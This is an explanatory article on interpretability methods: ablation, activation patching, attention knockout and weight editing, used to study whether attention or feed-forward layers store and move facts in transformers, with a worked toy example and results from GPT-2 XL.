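# Attention layers or feed-forward layers: what ablation and intervention studies show about which does what in transformers

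## Attention layers, feed-forward layers and the question asked of them

A transformer is a neural network that processes all the parts of a sequence, such as the words of a text, in parallel. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced it for machine translation, and according to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) it has dominated language modelling ever since. The network is a stack of blocks, each containing two kinds of layer. An attention layer lets the representation of one word take in information from other words. A feed-forward layer transforms the representation of each word on its own.

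Researchers want to know which functions attention layers perform and which feed-forward layers perform. They have studied factual recall most closely, in which a model produces a fact that it learned in training and that the prompt does not state. They remove, replace or edit one part of the network and measure the effect on the answer. What such an experiment can show depends on how the parts connect.

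### From a text to its next token

A language model takes a piece of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token. Tokens are the units into which the model's software splits text. They can be whole words but also, as *Lecture Notes on Statistical Physics and Neural Networks* (2026) explains, punctuation marks or parts of words such as "ing". A standard example from *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, by Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), is the prompt "The Space Needle is in the city of", which the model should continue with "Seattle". The paper uses several wordings of this prompt. Its diagrams split the name into three tokens, "Space", "Need" and "le", so the prompt as worded here has nine tokens.

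The model first swaps each token for a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, which it finds in a table (the embedding matrix). From then on every token position has its own running sum. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this sum the residual stream: the original embedding plus the output of every layer so far. The stream does no processing itself. Layers take their input from it and add their output to it, and whatever a layer adds stays there unless a later layer cancels it. At any one position, block number l changes the stream as follows:

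h(l) = h(l−1) + a(l) + m(l)

Here h(l−1) is the vector from the block below, a(l) is the output of the attention layer and m(l) is the output of the feed-forward layer. After the last block the model uses only the vector at the last position (the position of "of" in the example), so anything that favours "Seattle" over "Paris" must be in that vector by then. The model multiplies the vector by a final matrix to get a score for each token in its vocabulary (about 50,000 tokens in the GPT-2 models) and converts the scores into probabilities.

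Because the update is a sum, an experimenter can delete a(l) or m(l) at a single position, or replace it with a value from another run, and let the later blocks compute from the altered total. Papers usually number the blocks and use "layer 15" for both the attention and feed-forward halves of block 15.

### Inside the two layers

An attention layer consists of several heads that work in parallel, each with four matrices. The query, key and value matrices turn the vector at each position into three shorter vectors, called the query, the key and the value. To update the position of "of", a head takes the dot product of the query at "of" with the key at every position up to and including "of". It scales these scores and applies a softmax, which turns them into positive weights that sum to one. A mask gives later positions a weight of zero, so information flows only from left to right. The head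 then adds up the values, each multiplied by its weight, and the output matrix brings the result back to the size of the residual stream. The sum of all the heads' outputs is a(l). In the original model of Vaswani and colleagues, the stream had 512 numbers per position, and each of the eight heads worked with 64.

For one head, with A(i,j) as the weight that position i gives to position j, the calculation comes down to this:

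output at i = W_O W_V × (sum over j of A(i,j) × vector at j)

Elhage and colleagues point out that an attention head's computation has two separable parts. The query and key matrices determine A, and therefore which positions the head reads from. The value and output matrices, W_V and W_O, determine how the head transforms the vectors it reads. A head doesn't have to copy a vector faithfully, because the model learns the product W_O W_V in training, and that product can turn one vector into a very different one. Much of the later dispute about where facts are stored depends on this ability to transform vectors.

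A feed-forward layer takes the vector at one position, multiplies it by a matrix that widens it (from 512 numbers to 2,048 in the original transformer), sets the negative entries to zero or applies a similar but smoother function, and multiplies the result by a second matrix that narrows it again. It uses the same two matrices at every position. Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, count 8d² parameters in these two matrices and 4d² in the attention layer, where d is the length of the vector at each position. By that count, the feed-forward layers hold about two-thirds of a typical transformer's parameters.

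They also proposed an explanation of what those parameters do. Each entry of the widened vector, called a "neuron", has one row in each of the layer's two matrices. The row in the first matrix responds to some pattern in the input, and the layer adds the row in the second to the stream in proportion to that response. They call the first rows keys and the second rows values, by analogy with a look-up table. These are unrelated to the keys and values of an attention head.

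Some models run the two layers of a block in parallel. In GPT-J, a model with 28 blocks and 6 billion parameters, the feed-forward layer computes its output from h(l−1) alone, without a(l), and the update equation is unchanged. *GPT-NeoX-20B* (2022) gives efficiency as the main reason for this layout, which raised throughput by 15% in one code base. The layout affects how information is traced, because what attention gathers in one block reaches a feed-forward layer only in the next. In Pythia, a model family that also has parallel layers, the first feed-forward layer receives embeddings with no attention output added. Google DeepMind's interpretability team therefore treats it as a second embedding table in a series of posts on how language models recall facts.

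### Only attention moves information between positions

In the update equation, a(l) depends on the residual stream at the current position and all earlier ones, while m(l) depends only on the current position. Attention is therefore the only channel between positions, and *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023) concludes that any critical information from elsewhere in the prompt has to pass through it. Without attention, the vector at "of" would be identical for every prompt with "of" in ninth place, whether the earlier text named the Space Needle or the Eiffel Tower. Elhage and colleagues analyze a model with no layers of either kind, which can at best learn which tokens tend to follow the current one. Adding only feed-forward layers would still leave it unable to use the rest of the sentence.

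This makes experiments on attention layers ambiguous in a way that experiments on feed-forward layers are not. If blocking attention from "of" to the name removes the answer, the heads may have contained the fact or only carried it between positions, and the result would look the same. A feed-forward layer cannot carry information between positions. If it matters at the position of "le", it matters because of what it does to the vector there, though that could still be something other than supplying the fact.

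The rule holds for pure transformers. Hybrids such as Nemotron-H-8B, one of the models in *The Key Handoff* (2026), also have recurrent layers, which carry a memory along the sequence and so give information another way to move between positions.

### What the Space Needle prompt requires

To get from the nine tokens to "Seattle", a model has to do at least three things.

The model must combine the tokens "Space", "Need" and "le" to recognize the Space Needle, since "le" ends many words and doesn't identify a building on its own. The causal mask stops each token from receiving information from later ones, so the last subject token, "le", is the earliest position where the whole name can be combined. Only attention can combine it, because feed-forward layers process each position separately.

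It must also look up what it learned about the Space Needle. "Seattle" isn't in the prompt, so it must come from the parameters, but the architecture does not determine which ones. Nichani, Lee and Bietti (2024) proved this for a small case in *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories*. Their starting point is that a single matrix can serve as a memory. The matrix is the sum, over all the stored pairs, of the outer product of the answer's vector with the subject's vector. Multiplying it by one subject's vector returns that subject's answer plus some noise, because random vectors in a space of many dimensions are nearly perpendicular to one another. A matrix with d² entries can hold roughly d² associations, up to logarithmic factors.

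Nichani and colleagues then consider a one-block transformer that must find a subject token and a relation token (say, a country and "capital") among irrelevant tokens and give the matching answer. The model can reach perfect accuracy by storing the facts in either the attention value matrices or the feed-forward layer, provided that the parameters of whichever component is used grow roughly in proportion to the number of facts. In both cases, attention heads must still pick out the subject and relation tokens, which a feed-forward layer cannot do. The theorem shows only that such weights exist, and training on real text may produce either arrangement or a mixture.

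Finally, attention must carry the answer to "of", five positions after "le". The model must also select the right fact, because the Space Needle has a height and an opening date as well as a city. The words "is in the city of" come after the name, so the mask hides them from "le". A look-up at "le" can therefore only retrieve facts about the Space Needle in general, and the selection must happen in a later step. The model could also move the name to a later position first and do the look-up there. *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process* (Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg, 2026) reports that earlier studies found both orders: when the relation follows the name, models can also retrieve the attribute at the relation's tokens and at the last position.

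Google DeepMind's team separated the three operations in one narrow case. They gave Pythia 2.8B the names of 1,500 athletes and had it complete a sentence with the sport each one plays (baseball, basketball or American football). The first two blocks gathered the name at its last token, the next five feed-forward layers looked up the sport, and a few heads in later layers delivered it to the end of the prompt. The team then built a simplified version, with attention above the first two blocks held at its average and a fixed linear read-out in place of the delivery step. It still named the right sport for 85% of the athletes, and for up to 94% when more feed-forward layers took part. This strongly supports the division into stages, at least for a question with three possible answers and for athletes the team had selected because the full model got them right.

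### Three meanings of "where"

"Which layer carries this function?" can be a question about storage, about computation or about transport.

Storage concerns the weights, which stay fixed after training. Asking where a model stores the Space Needle's location means asking which parameters encode the association. Computation concerns a single run, such as the block and position at which "Seattle" first becomes available in the residual stream. Transport concerns the route information takes during that run, meaning which positions it leaves, which it reaches, and in which blocks it moves between them.

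The answers can differ for the same fact. One model might store the association in a feed-forward matrix of block 17, make it available at "le" when that block runs, and transfer it to "of" in block 30. Another might store it in the value and output matrices of a head in block 30, so that "Seattle" would be produced during the transfer and never be present at "le". Researchers have had to design separate experiments for each question. Meng and colleagues first intervened on activations, the vectors a model computes afresh for each prompt. This implicated certain layers in recall but didn't show how the weights store a fact, so they then intervened on the weights. Geva and colleagues stress that blocking attention tests where critical information propagates, not where it is located.

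Evidence that a component affects an answer is often mistaken for evidence that it stores the answer. *Darkness Visible* (2026) gives an example involving Dai and colleagues' method for finding "knowledge neurons", feed-forward neurons that supposedly store particular facts. Applied to 20 prompts in one layer, the method picked out many of the same neurons nearly every time, whatever the fact. Setting the 20 highest-ranked neurons to zero raised the probability of the right answer by 8 percentage points on average, whereas removing a stored fact should have lowered it. The neurons affected the output by pushing it towards function words. Dai and colleagues' result may still hold for BERT, the model they studied, which reads in both directions. *From Parameters to Answers* (Wei, Fang and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar point about the vectors in the stream. One vector may affect the answer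 because it contains the needed knowledge, and another because it directs later layers to that knowledge, but a change in the output is not enough to distinguish the two cases.

### Three views of factual recall

Meng and colleagues argue that feed-forward layers in the middle blocks recall a subject's properties from its assembled name at the last subject token, and that attention in higher layers copies the result to the end of the prompt. Geva and colleagues argue in their 2023 paper that attention layers also store some facts, since the heads that extract the answer often encode the link between subject and attribute in their parameters. Hochman and colleagues argue that a fact has no single location, because a model needs several layers, often not adjacent ones, to produce it, and usually has at least one other set of layers that could produce it too.

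On all of these views, attention carries information to the last position, and early or middle feed-forward layers do much to build up the representation of the subject. Meng and Geva disagree about whether the heads that deliver "Seattle" also store some of the mapping that produces it. Hochman and colleagues question an assumption behind the search for a single layer. Blocking attention from "of" to the name cannot decide between these views, because the answer should get worse under all of them.

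## How the interventions work

Most of the experiments compare an ordinary run of a model with a run in which the researcher has changed something. What the researcher can learn depends on what they change and what they put in its place. A model with one attention layer and one feed-forward layer, each outputting a single number, is small enough to work through by hand.

### A model small enough to check by hand

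Attention writes a number a into the residual stream. The feed-forward layer reads a and writes

m = max(0, 3a − 2)

The score of the right answer is a + m. On the clean prompt, which names the Space Needle, attention writes a = 2, so the feed-forward layer writes m = 4 and "Seattle" scores 6. On a corrupted prompt with no usable subject, attention writes 0. The feed-forward layer also writes 0, because 3 × 0 − 2 is negative, so the score is 0. Over the two prompts, a averages 1 and m averages 2.

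A change to a reaches the score twice, once directly and once through m, whereas a change to m reaches it once.

### Ablation

Ablation replaces a component's output with a value that carries no information about the current prompt, and the researcher measures how much worse the model does. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) describes two ways the replacement can do harm. It can delete information that later layers needed, which is the effect the experimenter wants to measure. It can also insert false information, so that later layers treat the prompt as a different one or receive a combination of signals that never occurred in training. Li and Janson call this second effect "spoofing", and the common methods differ largely in how much of it they cause.

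Zero ablation sets a layer's output to zero, which measures how the model performs when the layer adds nothing to the stream. In the example, zeroing attention removes all 6 points, because the feed-forward layer then also receives 0. Zeroing the feed-forward layer removes 4. Zero is not a neutral value, though, because later layers may depend on a vector that the layer writes in much the same form on every prompt. Removing that vector can disrupt them even though it carries no information about the Space Needle. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) reports that, as a result, a stripped-down model had to keep more components to go on performing well under zero ablation.

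Mean ablation replaces a layer's output with its average over a set of prompts. It measures how much the layer's response to this particular prompt matters, beyond what the layer writes on a typical one. Holding a at its average of 1 makes the feed-forward layer write 1, which lowers the score by 4, to 2. Holding m at its average of 2 lowers the score by 2, to 4. An average can still be a value the layer never writes. Attention writes only 2 or 0 in the example, and setting it to 1 makes the feed-forward layer produce an output it gives on neither prompt.

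Resample ablation replaces the layer's output with its output on another prompt, drawn at random, to show what happens when the layer behaves as if it had received a different input. The layer really does produce the inserted output, but that output carries content from the other prompt. An output recorded on a sentence about the Eiffel Tower may push the model towards "Paris" as well as remove support for "Seattle". In the example, half of the draws return the clean value and cause no drop, and the other half return 0. The average drop is 3 for attention and 2 for the feed-forward layer.

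Li and Janson's own method, optimal ablation, replaces a layer's output with the constant that does the least damage over all the prompts. It measures how well the model could do with no information from that layer. No other replacement that is independent of the prompt can give a smaller average loss, because a random replacement is a mixture of constants, and its average loss can't be lower than that of the best constant. There is no formula for this constant, so researchers search for it. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, starts from the mean and adjusts it by gradient descent for up to 1,000 steps. In the example, with squared error as the loss, the best constant for attention is 1.25, which gives a score of 3 on both prompts and a drop of 3 on the clean one. The best constant for the feed-forward layer is its mean, and the drop is again 2.

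The choice of replacement matters in real models too. When Li and Janson ablated GPT-2 small one component at a time, the median component's loss under optimal ablation was 11% of its loss under zero ablation. They attribute all of the excess loss under zero ablation to spoofing.

### Activation patching in both directions

Activation patching takes its replacement values from a second prompt that the researcher chooses. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) describes the procedure as three runs. The model first processes the clean prompt while the researcher saves its internal outputs. It then processes the corrupted prompt twice, first without changes and then with one component's output replaced by the one saved from the clean run.

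Restoration tests whether putting back one clean output is enough to recover the answer. In the example, restoring the attention layer's output sets a to 2, which makes the feed-forward layer output 4, so the score recovers all 6 points. Restoring the feed-forward layer's output sets m to 4 but leaves a at 0, so the score recovers 4 points.

The opposite procedure inserts a corrupted output into a clean run to test whether the model needs the clean output to keep its answer. Here the drop is 6 points for attention and 4 for the feed-forward layer. These drops match those from zero ablation only because the corrupted outputs in this example are zero. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, call the two directions "denoising" and "noising" and warn that they are not symmetric.

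Patching can only trace what differs between the two prompts. In Heimersheim and Nanda's example, the prompt is "The Colosseum is in", and patching from "The Louvre is in" finds the components that deal with the landmark. Patching from an Italian version of the sentence would instead find those that track the language, and patching between prompts that ask for the city and the country would find those that select which fact to report. A component that does the same thing on both prompts will not show up, however much the model depends on it. This selectivity is an advantage over ablation, which removes everything the component contributes, including its part in handling grammar.

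Meng and colleagues corrupted their prompts by adding random noise, scaled to three times the standard deviation of the embeddings, to the embeddings of the subject tokens. This method doesn't need a matching second prompt. Zhang and Nanda recommend swapping the subject for a similar one where possible, because noisy embeddings never occur in training and may disrupt more than the model's knowledge of the subject.

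To compare patches, researchers often rescale the result:

patch score = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

In the example, attention scores 1 and the feed-forward layer scores 2/3. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that scores can also be above 1 or below 0, since a patch can overshoot the clean result or push the model in the wrong direction.

Even swapping activations between two ordinary prompts can put the model in a state it would never reach by itself. In the example, restoring the feed-forward output combines m = 4 with a = 0, although the layer writes 4 only when a = 2. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) give a geometric version in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*. Suppose a model's natural states fill a disc of radius r. Combining one coordinate from one state with the other coordinate from another can give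 a point up to r√2 from the centre, outside the disc. This is harmless if later layers respond as they would have anyway, but misleading if it activates a pathway that ordinary inputs do not use, because the answer may then return for a reason unrelated to how the model normally works.

### Total, indirect and direct effects

The vocabulary for these measurements comes from mediation analysis, a branch of statistics that separates the routes by which a cause produces its effect. Let Y(x, z) be the answer's score when the model processes prompt x while one chosen component has the output it would give on prompt z. Then:

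total effect = Y(clean, clean) − Y(corrupted, corrupted)

indirect effect = Y(corrupted, clean) − Y(corrupted, corrupted)

direct effect = Y(clean, clean) − Y(corrupted, clean)

The total effect is the damage done by corrupting the prompt. The indirect effect is the part of that damage that restoring the component undoes. The direct effect is the rest, which must reach the answer by routes that avoid the component. The direct and indirect effects therefore always add up to the total, as *Beyond Surface Structure* (2024) sets out. In the example, the total effect is 6. Restoring the feed-forward layer gives an indirect effect of 4 and a direct effect of 2, while restoring attention gives an indirect effect of 6 and a direct effect of 0.

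Meng and colleagues use the probability of the right answer as Y and average the indirect effect over many factual statements. They leave out the direct effect, which they found noisy and uninformative.

Some researchers define the direct effect in the opposite order, as Y(clean, corrupted) − Y(corrupted, corrupted), which measures how much of the answer remains when only the chosen component is corrupted. In the example this is also 2. The two versions agree whenever the component's contribution adds to everything else, as in the linear model without interaction that *Cumulative Natural Direct and Indirect Effects for Causal Mediation Analysis* (2026) reviews. If the component matters only in combination with something else, the two versions differ, and the direct and indirect effects do not add up to the total effect. *Decomposition of Total Effect with the Notion of Natural Counterfactual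 Interaction Effect* (2020) counts the difference as a separate "mediated interaction", the part of the total that needs both routes at once.

A component's direct contribution to the output is a different measure, despite the similar name. Apart from a normalization step, the final scores are a sum of everything the layers wrote, so a researcher can read off each layer's term without intervening. Keng and Sun (2026) use this method in *Domain-Specific Jargon in Large Language Models* and note that it misses whatever a component does by changing the input to later layers. In the example, the direct contributions are 2 for attention and 4 for the feed-forward layer. They add up to 6, but attention's 2 doesn't include the effect it has by producing the feed-forward layer's input.

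### Severing

Severing measures how much of a recovery passes through one kind of layer. Meng and colleagues record the feed-forward layers' outputs at a given position in the corrupted run. They then restore a clean state at that position while holding those outputs at their recorded values, so that the restored state cannot change them. The difference in recovery between this and an ordinary restoration is the part that depended on the feed-forward layers. The same procedure works for attention layers.

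Restoring attention in the example recovers 6 points. With the feed-forward layer severed, m stays at 0 and the same restoration recovers only 2 points, so the other 4 went through the feed-forward layer.

Path patching is a finer version of ordinary patching in which a restored output reaches only one chosen later component. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend it for distinguishing two cases that look the same under ordinary patching. In the first, component A affects the answer only through component B. In the second, A affects the answer directly, and B only strengthens or weakens the signal. Restoring only A's direct path to the output has an effect in the second case but not the first.

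### Attention knockout

Geva and colleagues block the connection between two positions and leave both layers otherwise intact. They do so through the causal mask M, which a head adds to its scores before the softmax:

A = softmax(QKᵀ / √d + M)

Here Q and K hold the queries and keys, and d is the length of each query and key vector. The mask is normally zero for the current and earlier positions and minus infinity for later ones. To stop "of" from attending to "le", the experimenter also sets the mask entry for that pair to minus infinity in every head of the layer. The exponential of minus infinity is zero, so "le" gets no weight, and the softmax increases the weights on the remaining positions proportionally. For example, if a head had given "le" a weight of 0.6 and two other positions 0.3 and 0.1, those two weights would become 0.75 and 0.25.

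Knockout shows whether information needed for the answer travels directly between these two positions in these layers. Geva and colleagues cut the connection in several neighbouring layers at once, nine in GPT-2 and five in GPT-J, because the same information might otherwise cross a layer earlier or later. Information can still travel indirectly from "le" to "of" through "city", since "city" can still attend to "le" and "of" can still attend to "city". They also use a cruder knockout, which sets the output of either the attention layers or the feed-forward layers to zero at the last subject token for ten consecutive blocks. This zero ablation at a single position shows which kind of layer builds up the representation there.

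### Editing and freezing parameters

Unlike the methods above, weight editing changes the model's parameters. It tests whether changing one layer is enough to give the model a new answer. Meng and colleagues alter one feed-forward matrix so that the vector for the Space Needle retrieves "Paris" instead of "Seattle". They then check that the new answer also appears when they rephrase the prompt, and that unrelated facts stay the same. Success shows that the layer can control the answer, but not that the old answer came from there. In the numerical example, one could raise the clean score from 6 to 10 either by editing attention so that it writes 3, which makes the feed-forward layer write 7, or by leaving attention alone and changing the feed-forward formula to max(0, 5a − 2), which gives 8.

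Freezing intervenes even earlier, before training. The researcher fixes the parameters of one kind of layer, usually at their random starting values, trains the rest, and compares the result with a model in which every layer was trained. This tests whether the other layers can learn a function without help from the frozen ones. It can't show which layers perform that function in an ordinary model, because training may find a different solution when one kind of layer is frozen. If the feed-forward layer in the example could only write 0, attention might learn to write 6 instead.

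### Why the shares add up to more than the whole

| Intervention | Attention | Feed-forward layer |
|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation (points lost) | 6 | 4 |
| Mean ablation (points lost) | 4 | 2 |
| Resample ablation (points lost on average) | 3 | 2 |
| Optimal ablation (points lost) | 3 | 2 |
| Corrupted output inserted in the clean run (points lost) | 6 | 4 |
| Clean output restored in the corrupted run (points recovered) | 6 | 4 |
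| Clean output restored, other layer held at its corrupted value (points recovered) | 2 | 4 |

Restoring attention recovers all 6 points, and restoring the feed-forward layer recovers 4 of them. Both measurements are correct, but they add up to 10 because the 4 points that pass from attention through the feed-forward layer count toward both. Counting by route instead of by layer removes the overlap in this case, with 2 points going directly from attention to the score and 4 going through the feed-forward layer.

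How much attention contributes to the answer in this model depends on how the contribution is measured. Attention contributes everything if we measure what the answer would lose without its output, a third if we measure what it contributes without help from the feed-forward layer, and two-thirds if we compare its output with its average behaviour. One paper could therefore report that attention contributes everything and another that the feed-forward layer contributes two-thirds, and both could be correct. To interpret these percentages, readers need to know what replaced the output and which other layers could respond.

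The effects of individual layers can also add up to less than their combined effect, when the layers work only in combination. Zhang and Nanda compared restoring several adjacent feed-forward layers together with restoring each one separately and adding up the effects. Restoring them together typically gave a peak effect at least 20% higher than the sum. They suggest that the layers may perform some step jointly, or that restoring them all keeps corrupted information from flowing between them.

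### Necessity and sufficiency

A component's output is sufficient if restoring it in a corrupted run brings the answer back, and necessary if corrupting it in a clean run destroys the answer. Heimersheim and Nanda show with two small circuits that an output can be one without the other.

Suppose the answer appears only when components A and B both give their clean outputs. Each is necessary but not sufficient, so corrupting either one breaks the answer, while restoring only one doesn't recover it. An experimenter who only restored components one at a time would miss both. Now suppose either component can produce the answer by itself. Restoring one is enough, but corrupting one does no damage because the other still works, so ablating them one at a time would suggest that neither matters. Kadem and Zheng (2026), in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, conclude that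 where components interact or duplicate each other, importance is not a property of a single component. Self-repair, in which other components change their behaviour after an ablation, has a similar effect on the measurements.

Sufficiency also depends on what the restored output already contains. The feed-forward layer outputs 4 in the clean run only because it receives clean attention's output, so restoring that 4 also restores attention's effect on it. A stricter test removes everything except the chosen components and runs those alone. *Retrieval and competition* (2026), a study of a model trained on protein sequences, does this by zeroing all other components. In the example, the feed-forward layer running alone receives a = 0 and scores 0, although restoring its output recovered 4 points. Attention running alone scores 2, although restoring its output recovered 6.

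Neither test shows that a component is the only one that can do the job. In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) argue that patching supports a claim about the average effect of a particular change on the prompts tested. Anyone who calls the patched component "the" mechanism is also claiming that it is necessary and that no other route exists. They examined 186 claims from 50 papers and judged that about half could be read as stronger than their evidence, which they attributed more to unsettled terminology than to unreliable findings.

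A claim of necessity needs a control as well, because removing almost any large part of a network does some harm. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, compare the chosen components with a random set containing the same number of attention heads and feed-forward layers:

necessity = (accuracy without the random set − accuracy without the chosen set) / accuracy of the intact model

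A value near zero means that the chosen components matter no more than others of the same type. Without this control, a comparison between removing one attention head and removing a whole feed-forward layer could mostly reflect their difference in size.

### Why probability and logit difference can disagree

The score in the example represents a logit, which is a token's score before the model converts it into a probability. Researchers usually report either the probability of the right answer or the logit difference, which is the right answer's logit minus that of a chosen wrong answer such as "Paris". The choice of measure can change which component ranks highest.

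One reason is that adding 2 to a logit may raise the probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability, as Heimersheim and Nanda point out. This can reverse the ranking of components when results are averaged over prompts. Take two prompts on which only two answers are possible, with logit differences of −1 and −8 in the corrupted run. Restoring component A adds 2 to the logit difference on the first prompt only, while restoring component B adds 4 on the second only. Measured by logit difference, B is twice as important, with an average gain of 2 against 1. Measured by probability, A is far more important, with an average gain of 23 percentage points against less than one, because the second prompt starts so far from the right answer that adding 4 barely changes the probability.

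Probability also cannot fall below zero, so it can miss components that work against the right answer. Zhang and Nanda give the example of an attention head in GPT-2 small that does this when the model completes sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to". On their corrupted prompts, the right name had an average probability of only 0.03, so no patch could lower that average by more than 0.03. The head's effect of −0.022 was too small to meet their detection threshold. Logit difference has no lower bound, and it did detect the head.

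A third source of disagreement is that probability depends on the logits of the whole vocabulary, while logit difference uses only two of them. A component that raises the logits of all cities equally makes "Seattle" more probable but leaves its lead over "Paris" unchanged. Zhang and Nanda count this in favour of logit difference, since such a component carries no information specific to the Space Needle. But logit difference also rises when the wrong answer's logit falls. A corrupted run often strongly favours the wrong answer, so a patch that only damages the model can lower that answer's logit and look like a partial recovery. Heimersheim and Nanda still trust logit difference most where the measures conflict, but advise computing several and checking the logits of the individual answers.

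### Double dissociation

Evidence that two kinds of layer each matter for something does not show that they have different functions. Neuropsychologists faced the same problem with brain injuries. If damage to one region impairs reading but not speech, reading may just be the harder task and suffer first from any damage. If damage to another region impairs speech but not reading, the two results form a double dissociation, which is much stronger evidence that the regions have separate functions.

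Removing attention layers impairs factual recall as well as copying from the context, because recall also needs attention to move the fact to the last position. Removing all layers of one type therefore cannot show a clean double dissociation, in which losing feed-forward layers would impair recall but spare copying, and losing attention layers would do the reverse. A fair test has to limit the damage to certain positions, blocks or heads.

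Roll, Kries and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models*, looked for a crossed pattern in language use more generally. They set some or all of the entries in single attention or feed-forward matrices to zero in five models of about a billion parameters, then scored the resulting text for symptoms of aphasia, the loss of language after brain damage. Damage to feed-forward layers produced more vague, formulaic and off-topic text, while damage to attention did more to impair fluency and the form of words. Overall rates were close, with at least one symptom in 59.4% of responses after feed-forward damage and 56.8% after attention damage. The difference in the kind of symptom was consistent across the models but modest, so it is a difference of degree rather than one ability failing while another survives. Roll and colleagues also cite older work in which partial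 damage to small networks produced crossed deficits even though the networks had no separate modules.

Li and Subramani tested for the same kind of separation between six tasks, including addition, copying from the context and science questions, in five models. For each task, they identified the set of heads and feed-forward layers that mattered most. Removing a task's own set lowered accuracy on that task by only 0.7 percentage points more than removing another task's set, or 5.4 points more when they chose the sets by a different method. The sets overlapped heavily, mostly because they contained the same feed-forward layers. Sets of individual feed-forward neurons were much more specific to their tasks, which suggests that a whole feed-forward layer serves too many functions for its removal to isolate one of them.

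## The case that feed-forward layers recall facts and attention moves them

The case that feed-forward layers retrieve "Seattle" at the token "le" and attention only moves it began with a study of what feed-forward weights respond to. Interventions on GPT-2 XL later supplied most of the persuasive evidence.

### Feed-forward layers as key-value memories

Geva and colleagues, in their 2020 paper, rewrote the feed-forward layer as a sum over its neurons. Without bias terms, the layer computes

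FF(x) = f(x · Kᵀ) · V = sum over i of f(x · kᵢ) vᵢ

Here x is the vector the layer receives, f is the layer's non-linear function, and kᵢ and vᵢ are the key and value of neuron i, stored as row i of the matrices K and V. The dot product x · kᵢ measures how well the current text matches the key, which determines how much of vᵢ the layer adds to the stream. Older neural memories use nearly the same formula, but they pass the match scores through a softmax, so a strong match for one key reduces the weight of the others. A feed-forward layer applies f to each score separately, so many entries can be active at once.

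Any feed-forward layer fits this formula, even an untrained one, so interpreting it as keys and values is only interesting if they have recognizable contents. Geva and colleagues looked for such contents in a 16-block model trained on Wikipedia text, with 4,096 keys in each layer. They sampled ten keys per layer, retrieved the 25 training fragments that activated each key most strongly, and asked graduate students to look for patterns. The students found at least one pattern for every key. One key in the first layer responded to text ending in "substitutes", and one in the last layer responded to text about television shows. Up to layer 9, most patterns involved surface wording, and topics became more common after that.

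The values were harder to interpret than the keys. The researchers multiplied each value by the output matrix to see which token it favoured, then compared that token with the word that followed the fragment that most strongly activated the corresponding key. The two almost never matched in the first ten layers. Agreement then rose to 3.5%, far above the 0.0004% expected by chance, but most values remained unexplained. A typical input activated hundreds of entries, and in at least 68% of cases the layer as a whole favoured a token that no single entry favoured most.

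These are correlations, and most of the patterns are not facts. They make feed-forward layers a plausible place to look for facts, but Geva and colleagues did not remove or change any entry to see whether the model needed it. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) takes up the same formula and, as its title says, finds the entries almost as easy to interpret as the features that sparse autoencoders extract. (These are separate networks that researchers train to split a model's vectors into recognizable parts.)

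There is less doubt that a feed-forward layer could store facts this way. In *Stuffing MLPs Full of Facts*, Dugan, Garcia and colleagues (2025) constructed such layers without training them and proved that the layers return the right value for each key. As the number of facts grows, the number of parameters these layers need grows no faster than information theory requires. The researchers say it's still unclear how trained models store facts.

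### Causal tracing in GPT-2 XL

Meng and colleagues ran the kind of intervention that the key-value reading lacked. They tested GPT-2 XL, which has 48 blocks and 1.5 billion parameters, on 1,000 factual prompts that it completes correctly. The right answer had an average probability of 27.0% on the clean prompts. Adding noise of three standard deviations to the subject, with ten samples per prompt, reduced this to 8.5%. They report the average total effect as 18.6 percentage points. They then restored clean states one at a time and measured how much of the lost probability each one recovered.

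Two regions stood out. One was the last position in the last blocks, which was to be expected, since the model reads its answer from there. The other was the last subject token in the middle blocks. Restoring a single residual stream vector there, at layer 15, raised the right answer's probability by 8.7 points on average, almost half of the total effect. One vector at "le" could therefore recover much of the answer even though the embeddings of the whole name were still noisy. (The paper's appendix gives the probability after this restoration as 15.0%, which would be a gain of only 6.5 points. Both figures put the peak at layer 15.)

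That vector includes everything that attention and feed-forward layers have added at "le" up to that block, so its effect can't be attributed to either kind of layer alone. Meng and colleagues therefore also restored the outputs of one kind of layer at a time. Restoring a single layer's output generally had a negligible effect, and the published comparison comes from restoring ten adjacent layers at once, from four below the plotted layer to five above it. Restoring ten feed-forward layers at the last subject token recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for ten attention layers.

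| Run of GPT-2 XL | Average probability of the right answer |
|---|---|
| Clean prompt | 27.0% |
| Noise on the subject | 8.5% |
| Noise, with ten feed-forward outputs restored at the last subject token (centred on layer 17) | 15.0% |
| Noise, with ten attention outputs restored at the last position (centred on layer 32) | 16.5% |

Attention's largest effect was slightly bigger than the feed-forward layers', but it came later and at the other end of the prompt. We would expect this order if feed-forward layers recall the fact and attention then moves it.

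Ten layers are about a fifth of the network, so the result points to a broad band of feed-forward layers rather than a particular one. It also doesn't show that those layers could have produced "Seattle" from a corrupted name, because their clean outputs already depend on attention having helped assemble the name.

Meng and colleagues found the same pattern in models from GPT-2 Medium, with 334 million parameters, to GPT-NeoX, with 20 billion, and under several other kinds of noise. They also found it when they corrupted both the subject and the token after it, although the effects were somewhat smaller.

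Some prompts did not follow the average. When the model named the maker of Windows Media Player, the decisive token was "Windows", the first word of the name. When it named the headquarters of Mitsubishi Electric, its answer did not depend on "Electric". In both cases the earlier word is enough to identify the company, so the look-up can happen before the name is complete. These cases are compatible with feed-forward recall, but they weaken the claim that it always happens at the last subject token.

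### The severing test

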